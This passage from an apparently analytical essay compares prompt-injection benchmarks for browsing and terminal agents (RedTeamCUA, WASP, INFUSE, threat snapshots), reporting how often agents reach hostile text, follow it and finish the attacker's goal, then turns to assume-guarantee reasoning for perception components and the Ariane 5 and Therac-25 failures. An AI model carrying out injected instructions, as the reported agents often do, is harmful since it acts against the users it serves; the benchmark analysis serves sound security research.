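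Operator's checks stopped 33 runs, but the model would probably have ignored the attack in some of them anyway. Without the checks, it ignored the attack in 16 of the 39 runs that reached the page, compared with only six of 46 with them. The checks also protect only users who heed the warning. A careless user may see nothing suspicious in the results, because whenever an attack on Operator or Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in these full runs, the agent also completed the user's task.

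### Why the gap looks too large

The comparison probably exaggerates how many midway failures are false alarms. In the midway test, an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs. Liao and colleagues don't state how many times they ran each task from the beginning, but they give one outcome per task, which suggests a single run.

Their results for the whole benchmark make it possible to estimate the effect. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be the shares of tasks on which an attack succeeded in at least one, at least two and all three runs. The average success rate of a single run is then

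(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃)/3.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this is (42.9% + 32.5% + 21.6%)/3, or 32.3%. Dividing by *a*₁ shows that on tasks where an attack worked at least once, it worked in about 75% of runs. If the 50 tasks are typical of these, the drop for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is from about 75% to 50%, not from 100%. The same calculation gives a drop from about 54% to 42% for Operator without checks, and from about 18% to 10% with them. The 50 tasks were probably easier to attack than most, so the true midway rates may be somewhat higher than these estimates.

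Counting any success in three runs also affects how well Operator's checks seem to work. The checks cut successful attacks by about half in the midway test and by about three quarters in the full runs. The counting rule could account for the whole difference, because a check that misses 24% of attacks in one run will miss an attack at least once in three runs 56% of the time, if the misses are independent. A single run better measures one user's risk, while repeated runs better measure what a persistent attacker can achieve.

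The choice of tasks also widens the gap. Liao and colleagues picked the 50 tasks with the highest attack success across agents in the midway test. On the whole benchmark, the midway rates were only 42.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 30.9% for Operator without checks and 7.6% for Operator with them. The midway figures for the 50 tasks probably come from the same runs used to select them. If so, some tasks were selected partly by luck and would score lower in a second midway test.

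This selection also hides the opposite error, in which an attack fails when tested from the middle of a task but works from the beginning. The offline steering test missed many failures this way, and the midway test could too, because it gave agents only ten steps, compared with 50 in the full runs. No agent stole a file through the forum or the file-sharing site within ten steps, although they tried in 8% to 88% of cases, depending on the agent and site. Some of those attempts might have succeeded with more steps.

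The user's request also differed slightly. Some agents in the midway test wasted steps leaving the page to check that it was the right one, so the researchers reworded the tasks to make this clear. The effect of that change is unknown, but other changes to the request had large effects in the midway test:

| Agent | Vague request | Detailed request | Request only to report the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
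| GPT-4o | 66.8% | 65.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| Operator without checks | 41.4% | 21.1% | 1.4% |

The attacker doesn't control what the user asks for, but even the full runs assume a request that leads to the tampered page. The 50% rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

### Better agents find the page

The agent failed to reach the page in 11 to 15 of the 50 full runs with Operator without checks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. For the three newer Claude models, the number was between zero and two. Dividing a full run into three stages shows how this affected the attacks:

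P(attack succeeds) = P(agent reaches the page) × P(it follows the text, once there) × P(it finishes, once it has started).

The counts from the full runs give these rates:

| Agent | Reached the page | Followed the text | Finished the attack | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator without checks | 78% | 59% | 91% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 91% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78% | 77% | 80% | 48% |
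| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the hostile text 91% of the time once it encountered it, and Opus 4.5 did so 89% of the time. Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded far more often because it was better at finding the page with that text and finishing what it started. A developer who dismissed the 15 unreached cases as false alarms would have been wrong about many of them as soon as Opus 4.5 arrived.

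Opus 4.6 reached the page in all 50 runs. It recognised the attack in 25 and carried it out in the other 25, so poor browsing and unfinished attempts no longer protected the user. The fall from 83% to 50% came entirely from the model resisting the attack more often.

The table leaves out Sonnet 4.5 because ten of its runs stopped suddenly and the published categories cover only 47 of its 50 runs. Opus 4.5 has results for only 46 tasks, but even if the other four attacks had all failed, its overall rate would still be 76%. The differences between the three oldest agents' overall rates are small enough to be due to chance.

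Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured reachability in a simpler setting. Each of the 20 tasks required three tools in order, and Rashidi planted an attack in one tool's output. GPT-4o-mini carried out the attack in 60% of runs when it was in the first tool's output, 20% when in the second's and 10% when in the third's.

Most of the first drop occurred because the agent often didn't see the attack text. In 13 of the 20 runs with the attack in the second tool's output, the agent finished before making a second tool call. It followed the attack in four of the other seven runs, compared with 12 of the 18 runs in which it saw the text in the first tool's output. With so few runs, it is hard to tell whether those two rates differ.

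Rashidi suggests that a developer could clean only the first tool's output, since 67% of the successful attacks came from that output. This seems risky because GPT-4o-mini often skipped steps the task called for, and a more thorough agent would read the later outputs too.

### Attacks that agents start but don't finish

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) also directed the agent to the page with the hostile text, so poor browsing can't explain most of their failed attacks. They tested web agents on 84 cases, using copies of Reddit and the software development site GitLab. For each run, a language model judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task, and a fixed rule checked whether the attacker had achieved their goal.

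Attacks diverted the agents in 17% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and set-up, but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues call this gap "security by incompetence" in the published version. The agent using OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates on both measures. The researchers traced GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it sometimes went back to the user's task and often got confused, clicking on irrelevant things while still reasoning about the attacker's goal.

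How much an agent's incompetence protects the user depends on the attacker's goal. In WASP, attacks diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 45 cases, and the model completed the attacker's goal in three of them. In RedTeamCUA's full runs, the same model completed 25 of the 32 attacks it started. Many of WASP's goals take several steps on a website, such as creating an access token and sending it to the attacker, whereas some of RedTeamCUA's take a single command. The 50 RedTeamCUA tasks were also chosen because attacks on them tended to work. If agents fail at long procedures, an attacker can choose a goal that takes fewer steps.

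A lower attack success rate can therefore be a sign of a worse agent. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) compares two sizes of OpenCUA, an open model for computer use. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against the larger model in some categories, but in its records, it would identify the harmful command and then run an unrelated one.

An agent's caution can also hide failures. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the agent had often put off financial actions because the request left out details. For the main experiments, the researchers told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. A company that wants fewer interruptions might give its agent the same instruction, which could expose the hidden failures.

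### Freezing a single decision

The midway tests still run the agent for several steps, but *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) isolates a single call to the language model in a "threat snapshot". This is possible because a language model keeps no memory between calls, so everything it uses to choose its next action has to be in the text it receives. A snapshot consists of that text at one moment, the place where the attacker's words enter it, the attacker's goal, and a rule that scores the model's output from 0 to 1.

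Bazinska and colleagues wrote snapshots for ten imagined applications, each with three levels of defence, and turned them into a game in which 947 people tried to break the applications. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers tried 210 of the strongest on 34 models, five times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure, which suggests that its good results elsewhere aren't only due to inaction. Larger models weren't consistently safer than smaller ones, but letting a model reason before answering usually helped.

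Snapshots make it easy to compare models because every model gets the same input. But as Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge, a snapshot with a poisoned document can't show how likely a real system is to retrieve that document. They also argue that a model that is weak in a single step will be weak over many. In WASP, attacks diverted o1 in 72 of 84 cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 14, which is evidence against this claim if "weak" means that the attacker gets what they want.

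Testers can split a longer attack into a chain of snapshots, one for each decision the attacker needs. If an attack needs five decisions and the model makes each one as the attacker wants 80% of the time, given that it did so for the earlier ones, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time. But each later snapshot has to assume what the model did earlier, which is also the problem with having a new model continue a recorded conversation.

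Some tests replace the agent's tools instead. ToolEmu, an early example from 2023, uses a language model to imitate the tools, as some production replays now do. This lets testers follow an agent beyond one decision without risking real damage, but Liao and colleagues argue that the approach misses harms that arise only when an agent operates a real interface.

### Full runs with newer models

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents from the beginning of a task. The agents work in a command-line terminal on 40 jobs, such as debugging and deploying software, and may come across any of 56 attacks in files, program output and other places. The 19 models range from small, old ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are recent but no longer the strongest.

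A language model judged that the attack had influenced the agent's actions in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. Automatic checks for evidence such as altered files found a successful attack in 15.4% of runs. The gap between the two rates is much narrower than in WASP, which is expected if agents now finish more of what they start, but the two benchmarks use different attacks and scoring.

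Models that took more steps on the same jobs without an attack also tended to be more vulnerable (a correlation of about 0.50), but for any one model, longer runs were no more vulnerable than shorter ones. The first result would fit the reachability explanation, since an agent that does more may come across more hostile text, but the second suggests that the number of steps may reflect some other difference between models. Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, tended to be slightly less vulnerable overall (a weak correlation of −0.28 between score and attack success), even though skill at browsing had made Opus 4.5 easier to exploit.

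Researchers still test agents from the middle of a task. *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) places agents directly at the hostile text, gives them ten steps and counts an attack as successful if the agent intends to carry it out, so that a lack of skill can't hide susceptibility. In one condition, the average attack rate was 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 51.8% for GPT-5.1. These rates measure susceptibility and don't predict how often agents would complete the attacks.

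*Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a newer computer-use model, gives each agent's RedTeamCUA attack rate alongside the share of user tasks it completed, so readers can see whether an agent with a low attack rate also completes few tasks. Starting midway should change the measured attack rate less for agents that reach the page as reliably as Opus 4.6, and the main reason to do it will be to avoid running the extra steps.

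## Deriving a component's requirements from the system's

Lifting deals with failures one at a time, after a tester has found them. An engineer can also work out in advance which component errors the whole system can tolerate, and then test the component only for worse ones. This replaces an arbitrary requirement, such as finding a stop sign in every frame, with one derived from the system's requirements.

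This approach relies on assume-guarantee reasoning, which splits a claim about a system into two claims about its parts. Let *P* be the requirement on the system and *A* an assumption about the component. The engineer has to show that:

- the rest of the system meets *P* whenever the component satisfies *A*; and
- the component satisfies *A*.

Suppose the rest of the system guarantees a property *P* as long as the component satisfies a condition *A*. If the component does satisfy *A*, the whole system meets *P*. The engineer can check the rest of the system without running the component, and check the component without running the rest. For a car, *P* might be that it never hits a stationary obstacle, and *A* that its detector never misses an obstacle too many times in a row.

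### How many misses a braking car can tolerate

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

*v*²/2*a* = 400/12 = 33.3 metres.

The detector can recognise an obstacle from 60 metres away, and the car brakes fully after a single detection. That leaves a buffer of 26.7 metres in which the detector can afford to miss. The camera takes ten frames a second, so the car moves 2 metres between frames. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) gives a formula for the number of frames certain to fall within a buffer of length *r*, at speed *v* and frame rate *f*:

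*k* = ⌊*rf*/*v*⌋ = ⌊26.7 × 10/20⌋ = 13.

The brackets mean rounding down. The detector can therefore miss the obstacle 12 times in a row if it succeeds on the 13th frame. The table assumes the worst timing, where the car is only 58 metres away when the first usable frame arrives.

| Misses in a row | Distance at first detection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 m | Stops 24.7 m short |
| 1 | 56 m | Stops 22.7 m short |
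| 12 | 34 m | Stops 0.7 m short |
| 13 | 32 m | Hits the obstacle at 14 km/h |
| 20 | 18 m | Hits the obstacle at 49 km/h |

In this example, a single missed frame is harmless, but 13 in a row can cause a crash. The limit depends heavily on speed, and at 90 km/h the detector can safely miss only two frames in a row. Above about 97 km/h, the stopping distance is more than 60 metres, so even a perfect detector can't prevent a crash. The redesigned stop-sign attacks worked because they concentrated misses at the distances that matter in this calculation.

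*The missing link* (2021) does a similar calculation for a car braking for a stopped car ahead, also at ten frames a second. A crash requires braking to be interrupted for at least five frames, and the tracker drops the stopped car only after nine misses in a row, so the detector must miss it at least 14 times. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same figures. The 2021 rule counts any 14 misses, consecutive or not, because some interrupted runs are also dangerous. But 14 isolated misses would never make the tracker drop the car, so simplifying a requirement in this way to make it easier to test can bring back false alarms, where the detector breaks the rule without causing danger.

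Engineers can also derive an acceptable error rate. *MTBF Model for AVs* calculates the highest acceptable rate of missed objects from a target rate of severe accidents. It assumes that this miss rate doesn't depend on speed, which may be wrong because missing more distant objects starts to matter as the car goes faster.

### Searching only where the component's answer matters

Most systems are too complicated for a calculation this simple. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, use simulation to find the situations in which a component's errors could matter. Their method has five steps:

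1. Replace the component with a perfect one and simulate the system from many starting conditions. If the system fails, the component isn't to blame.
2. Replace the component with one that is always wrong and simulate again. If the system still succeeds, it doesn't need the component's answer.
3. Keep the starting conditions in which the system succeeds with the perfect component and fails with the always-wrong one. This is the region of uncertainty.
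4. Run the real component alone on inputs from this region and look for errors.
5. Simulate the whole system with the errors found, and report those that break the system's requirement. If none do, adjust the region and search again.

The first three steps don't use the real component, so the simulation needs only a few numbers, such as speed and distance, instead of images. The last step is a form of lifting, but it is easier than usual because the tester made each image to match a particular starting condition.

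Dreossi and colleagues tried this on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. Its radar measures distances exactly up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the car relies on an image classifier, AlexNet, to recognise a stationary vehicle ahead and trigger a warning. They considered starting speeds up to 40 mph and distances up to 60 metres. They generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying only its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They then tested AlexNet on 1,000 evenly spread combinations. It did worst when the car was in the middle of the road.

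They then simulated the braking system with some of these errors. The table shows the smallest gap between the two vehicles, which is negative if the simulated car drives through the obstacle.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Smallest gap | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.6 m | True |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.9 m | True |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.4 m | True |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.9 m | False (masked) |
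| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.4 m | False (masked) |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.7 m | False (masked) |

These examples were selected, so they don't show that half of AlexNet's errors are dangerous. A further test supports the claim that its errors caused the crashes. When the researchers moved the vehicle in the 27 mph case sideways to a position where AlexNet recognised it, the simulated car stopped with 9.1 metres to spare.

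The crash is still strange, because with the brakes assumed earlier, a car at 25 mph needs only about 10 metres to stop, so radar that works from 30 metres should be enough. Dreossi and colleagues don't explain this. The controller may respond badly when it gets no early warning. If so, fixing it would shrink the region of uncertainty, and the same classifier might then be good enough.

Another classifier, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres away. The error is a false alarm, though it looks like the worst of all. At that distance the controller uses radar and ignores the classifier, which masks the failure. In a second simulator, the car had no radar and depended on a network to recognise cows. Most of the errors the researchers tried there led to a collision.

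The method can find failures, but finding none doesn't prove that the system is safe. A component that is always wrong may also be less dangerous than one that is sometimes wrong. For example, if a detector reports an obstacle whenever the road is clear, the car may never start moving and so never hit anything. A detector that is wrong half the time could cause a crash that step 2 would miss. The AlexNet experiment avoids this problem because there is always a vehicle ahead.

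### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the exact boundary between tolerable and intolerable errors instead of searching for examples. This boundary, called the weakest assumption, forbids nothing unnecessarily, because a component satisfies it if and only if the whole system is safe.

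One example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and the direction it is pointing. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35° away from it. In the simplest model, the plane's position can be left, centre or right, and its heading can be left, straight or right. TaxiNet therefore has nine possible outputs, and the controller responds by steering the plane straight, left or right.

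Păsăreanu and colleagues first check that the plane stays safe if TaxiNet is always correct. They then let TaxiNet give any answer at every step and find all the sequences of answers that lead to an unsafe state. They remove every answer after which nothing can prevent an unsafe state. The remaining sequences are the weakest assumption.

From this, they also extract rules for single images. In the model, the number of acceptable answers depends on where the plane is:

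| True position and heading | Acceptable answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | 9 of 9 | The next answer can correct a wrong turn |
| Right, straight | 6 of 9 | The plane must not turn further right |
| Right, pointing right | 3 of 9 | The plane must turn left |

In the last case, TaxiNet may wrongly report that the plane is pointing straight ahead, or that it is in the centre and pointing right. The controller turns left either way, so both errors are harmless, although an ordinary accuracy test would count them as failures.

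The rules for single images can still produce false alarms. TaxiNet might give a bad answer when the plane is on the right and pointing right, but if it never steers the plane into that position, the failure can't occur in normal operation. The weakest assumption accounts for this because it covers whole sequences.

The simple model can also produce false alarms because it treats a plane 3 metres right of the centre line the same as one almost 8 metres right of it. If either plane is pointing right and goes straight, the model counts it as leaving the taxiway, although the closer plane may have plenty of time to correct its course. With 101 position bands instead of three, the model of the controller and the plane grew from 99 states to 92,709. The researchers could still calculate an assumption in 82 seconds, but a system with many more variables might be too large for this method.

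It isn't feasible to prove that the camera and the network always satisfy the assumption, so Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest checking TaxiNet's answers as the plane moves and stopping the system if they violate it. They used error rates from 11,108 images to estimate how often the system would stop. The probability of at least one stop approached 100% as runs got longer, although more slowly with a more accurate version of TaxiNet. These checks make the modelled plane safe, but they may stop it too often to be useful.

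### Perception contracts

Unlike the weakest assumption, a perception contract depends on how a particular network behaves, because engineers fit it to data on the network's errors. For each true state of the system, the contract specifies a set of estimates that the network may give. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) require that the network's estimates stay inside these sets (conformance) and that the system is safe whenever they do (correctness). Making the sets larger helps with conformance but makes correctness harder to prove.

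Li and colleagues applied this to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. Their algorithm fits a contract, then calculates everywhere the plane could go if the estimates stayed within it. If any of these paths leaves the permitted corridor, the algorithm removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors and tries again. After 12 rounds, it found a range of lighting in which every path stayed inside the corridor. It excluded some conditions in which sun glare made the runway too bright for the network.

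The proof requires every estimate to satisfy the contract, but only 92.4% of the sampled estimates did. In 30 random landings under the accepted lighting, about 410 of 30,000 estimates were outside the contract, but all 30 landings stayed in the corridor, so these component-level failures were all masked. Under the excluded lighting, eight of ten landings left the corridor. The contract was therefore much better at identifying dangerous conditions than dangerous individual errors. However, 30 safe landings are too few to rule out a failure rate of almost 10%.

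Contracts can also help a system correct errors while it runs. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use a network's estimate to work out which true states could have produced it, then control the car as though the most dangerous of these were true. They tested this in 54 simulated cruise-control scenarios, most of them in bad weather. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe with the real networks. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe, and those trips took only 2.8% longer on average. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the predicted range, which Miao and colleagues believe caused the failures. If they are right, the safe landings are not enough reason to dismiss every contract violation as harmless.

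Many published safety guarantees may be missing this step. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) reviews the assumptions behind these guarantees and finds that the guarantees often leave the reliability of perception unstated.

### Contracts for language-model agents

These methods need a model of the rest of the system and a precisely stated requirement. Both are available for a braking car, but may not be for an agent that handles email or writes software. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the parts of an agent's behaviour that ordinary code can check.

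Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write rules about sequences of tool calls. A rule might require approval before any refund and limit refunds to $42. If the agent tries to refund $50, a checker blocks the call. On a benchmark of customer-service procedures, the checker raised the share of forbidden requests blocked from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted requests barely changed (91% to 90%). Putting the rules in the agent's prompt blocked 94% of forbidden requests, but success on permitted ones fell to 64%.

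The checker gave less complete protection against prompt injection. It reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%, partly by using the benchmark's information about which recipients and other targets were legitimate for each task. A real mail assistant wouldn't have such a list. Across all the models tested, most of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call. Some only changed what the agent wrote to the user.

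Xiao and colleagues also take many rules from policy documents instead of deriving them from the harm the system must avoid. In one customer-service benchmark, 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. The company may have good reasons for this rule, but knowing that a run broke it is almost no help in predicting whether the task will succeed.

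In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. For each call, they worked out what the surrounding program needed from the model, then compared this with what the code enforced. The code failed to meet 63% of the expected constraints, and only 5.3% of the calls met all of theirs. The researchers then tried to exploit 60 weaknesses resulting from these gaps. They succeeded with 38, and adding the missing checks stopped all 38. The other 22 remain unconfirmed.

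In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose combining probabilities where exact guarantees are impossible. They would check an agent's plan, then the state of the world before the agent carries out the plan, and then its actions as it performs them. If each layer works 98% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, all three work about 94% of the time (0.98³). But these probabilities are hard to estimate because the steps in an agent's run depend on each other, and engineers have to estimate them again whenever they change the model.

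Bensalem and colleagues also want guarantees that weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly wrong. That requires a way to measure how wrong the assumption is. An engineer can measure an aircraft's position error in metres, but there is no adequate measure of how much two plans differ in meaning. Changing "archive" to "delete" alters only one word of the mail assistant's plan, but the user could lose their messages.

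The benefit of deriving a requirement for the assistant's planner depends on the code around the planner. Suppose the system must never send payroll data outside the company. If the output filter reliably blocks such messages, the planner can write any plan without breaking this requirement. Now suppose the system must never delete mail against the user's wishes. Nothing downstream checks deletions, so the weakest assumption about the planner that guarantees this is that it never orders an unwanted deletion, which is hardly easier to test than the original requirement. The engineer could instead make the tool-calling step ask the user to confirm every deletion. The planner could then make mistakes without losing any mail, as long as the user reads each request before approving it.

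## Whether to fix a failure that does not lift

After a round of isolated red-teaming, a company may have hundreds of planner failures that nobody has managed to reproduce in the whole mail assistant. Its engineers can retrain the planner to remove them, or leave them and work on something else. (A manifest error needs no lift, so the choice arises only for failures that depend on what the planner receives.)

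The case for leaving failures that do not lift is that only a whole system can be safe or unsafe, false alarms use up testers' time, and fixing them may not make the system safer. The case for fixing them is that the system around a component changes, and the company may not notice when a false alarm becomes a real one.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

The first argument comes from safety engineering. Leveson (2012) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of systems and that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, shut down the descent engines when it received a signal from the landing legs, as its requirements specified. No component had failed, but NASA lost the spacecraft. Conversely, a system with unreliable components can be safe if its design stops their failures from creating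 a hazard. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall, which is more dangerous even though the gun is equally reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply similar reasoning to language models. A phishing email may look like any other email about a deadline, because the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences outside the model, such as email scanners.

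But their essay is mainly about misuse. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, which account for most of the planner's failures. They also don't say that red-teaming a model is useless. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

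Safety does seem to depend on context, but that doesn't justify closing a report for good, because the verdict that a failure is a false alarm then depends on context too. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) likewise warns that software reused from a system where it was safe may be unsafe in another. She wants engineers to build protection against software errors into both the system and the software.

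### What a false alarm costs

Checking Gross and colleagues' 181 false alarms at three to four minutes each would have taken nine to twelve hours, which testers could have spent attacking the whole system. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend testing the whole system in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, based on their work at Microsoft. They start from the harm an attacker might cause and work backwards, because attacks on a model alone may not work against the finished product. Testing only the model can also miss serious problems. In one video-processing product, they found an outdated copy of the FFmpeg video software that could give an attacker access to internal resources.

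They also advise against testing for failures that a model isn't capable of. A small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text, won't obey instructions written in it, so testing it with such instructions is probably a waste of time. But the tests may become necessary once the company installs a larger model. Newer agents have already reached hostile pages that older ones failed to reach.

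They also recommend that developers assume a language model given untrusted input can produce any output, which makes individual planner failures seem less important. A company that designs its assistant on this assumption learns little from one more bad plan, because the tool-calling step already has to handle bad plans.

But Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe the aim of security as making an attack cost more than it is worth. Retraining the planner can help with this even if it doesn't stop every attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* similarly recommends that red teams test whole systems under realistic threat models, but leaves room for research on speculative attacks that might become practical later.

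### Training on unrealistic attacks

Fixing a false alarm wastes time unless the fix also protects against real failures. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether such fixes do this for three kinds of classifier. They trained some versions on unrealistic attacks, which take little compute to generate, and others on realistic ones, then tested all of them against realistic attacks.

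For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words ("pKorly executed comedy"), while the realistic attacks replaced words with synonyms. For botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the unrealistic attack changed network traffic measurements without keeping them consistent with each other. For Windows malware, the realistic attack altered actual programs and checked that they still ran, while the unrealistic ones changed only the feature vectors.

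The table shows the percentage of realistic attacks that each version classified correctly. The text results are for TextFooler, one of two synonym attacks, and the malware result in the third column is for the best of three unrealistic attacks.

| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic attacks added | Realistic attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
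| News articles | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Unrealistic training worked fully for botnets. For text, it gave between 12% and 31% of the improvement from realistic training, and somewhat more against the other synonym attack. For malware, it gave almost no improvement, with a gain of 0.6 percentage points, or about six programs out of roughly a thousand.

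Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely the two kinds of attack resemble each other. In the botnet data, both kinds changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from one network port. In the malware data, they changed the features in quite different directions. But similar directions aren't enough by themselves, because the directions were about as similar for text as for botnets. The synonym attacks also reached a wider range of inputs than the misspellings.

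The malware result may partly reflect how small the unrealistic changes were, since the realistic ones were about 2,000 times larger by the researchers' measure. Training on one of the unrealistic attacks didn't help even though it obeyed every rule the researchers had written for valid features, so making artificial inputs look more plausible may not be enough.

Using four times as many unrealistic examples didn't help with text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small number doesn't help, no number will, which is a strong claim to base on a fourfold increase. Unrealistic attacks are attractive because they are faster to generate. One malware example took 0.002 seconds with the fastest method and 45 seconds with the realistic one.

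These results concern learned components. If a function crashes on a short buffer, a programmer can add a length check and be confident that it works. Retraining the planner on a message that misleads it may leave it vulnerable to other misleading messages. Before paying for a lot of retraining, the company could retrain the planner a little and then attack the whole assistant with hostile emails that are known to work.

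### Ariane 5

The case for fixing unreachable failures depends on how often systems change in ways that expose them. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after its main engine's ignition sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software from Ariane 4 that converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767.

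Engineers had known that conversions like this could fail. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They did not explain the decision in the source code, which made it hard for outside reviewers to spot.

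The overflow could not happen on Ariane 4 because its flight path kept the number within the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number exceeded the limit and the backup guidance unit shut down. The active unit, which ran the same software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

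Leaving unreachable failures alone is safe only if people check them again when the system changes, which did not happen for Ariane 5. The decision did no harm on Ariane 4, so supporters of this policy could argue that the mistake was failing to repeat the check. The Board found that a ground test using simulated signals for the new flight path would have exposed the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's requirements. They had also used a simulated guidance unit in the full-flight simulations, partly because they considered the real one fully tested.

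Engineers could have prevented the Ariane 5 accident without protecting the conversion, by turning off the calculation at lift-off. It served no purpose after that point on Ariane 5. On Ariane 4, it had stayed on so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they had done once, in 1989. The error was also harmless until the software responded by shutting down a healthy computer, so the Board recommended that sensors always keep sending their best estimates.

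### Therac-20 and Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. It shared software with an older machine, the Therac-20. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a fault that both machines had. If an operator chose X-ray treatment by mistake and quickly changed it to electron treatment, one part of the software could keep the old settings while another moved equipment into position for the new ones.

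On the Therac-20, separate protective circuits kept the beam off when this happened. They masked the failure, which only blew fuses. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for this protection. In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, was due to receive 180 rads but received a dose later estimated at 16,500 to 25,000, and he died five months later.

Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the Tyler machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the error message that had appeared during the treatment. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same quick correction, and another patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist and the operator eventually reproduced the message by practising the correction until they could make it fast enough. AECL's engineer couldn't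 reproduce it until the physicist explained that the correction had to be made quickly.

The Therac-20's fault came to light only after the Tyler accidents, so engineers did not knowingly leave a masked failure in place. But there had been a warning at the University of Chicago, where the Therac-20 sometimes blew fuses three times a week when new students were using it. A physicist there, Frank Borger, connected the blown fuses with the students' unusual ways of editing the settings and traced them to the same bug.

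The mail assistant's output filter could give a similar warning if it logged every message it blocked. An engineer could then see how often the planner would have sent payroll data outside the company without the filter.

Fixing every known fault may not make a system safe. Leveson and Turner write that correcting the Therac-25's software flaws one at a time did not make it safe, because complex software always has another bug. The Therac-20's hardware circuits protected patients from a fault that nobody had found, which is a good reason to keep such protection even after fixing the faults it is known to mask.

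### One model in many products

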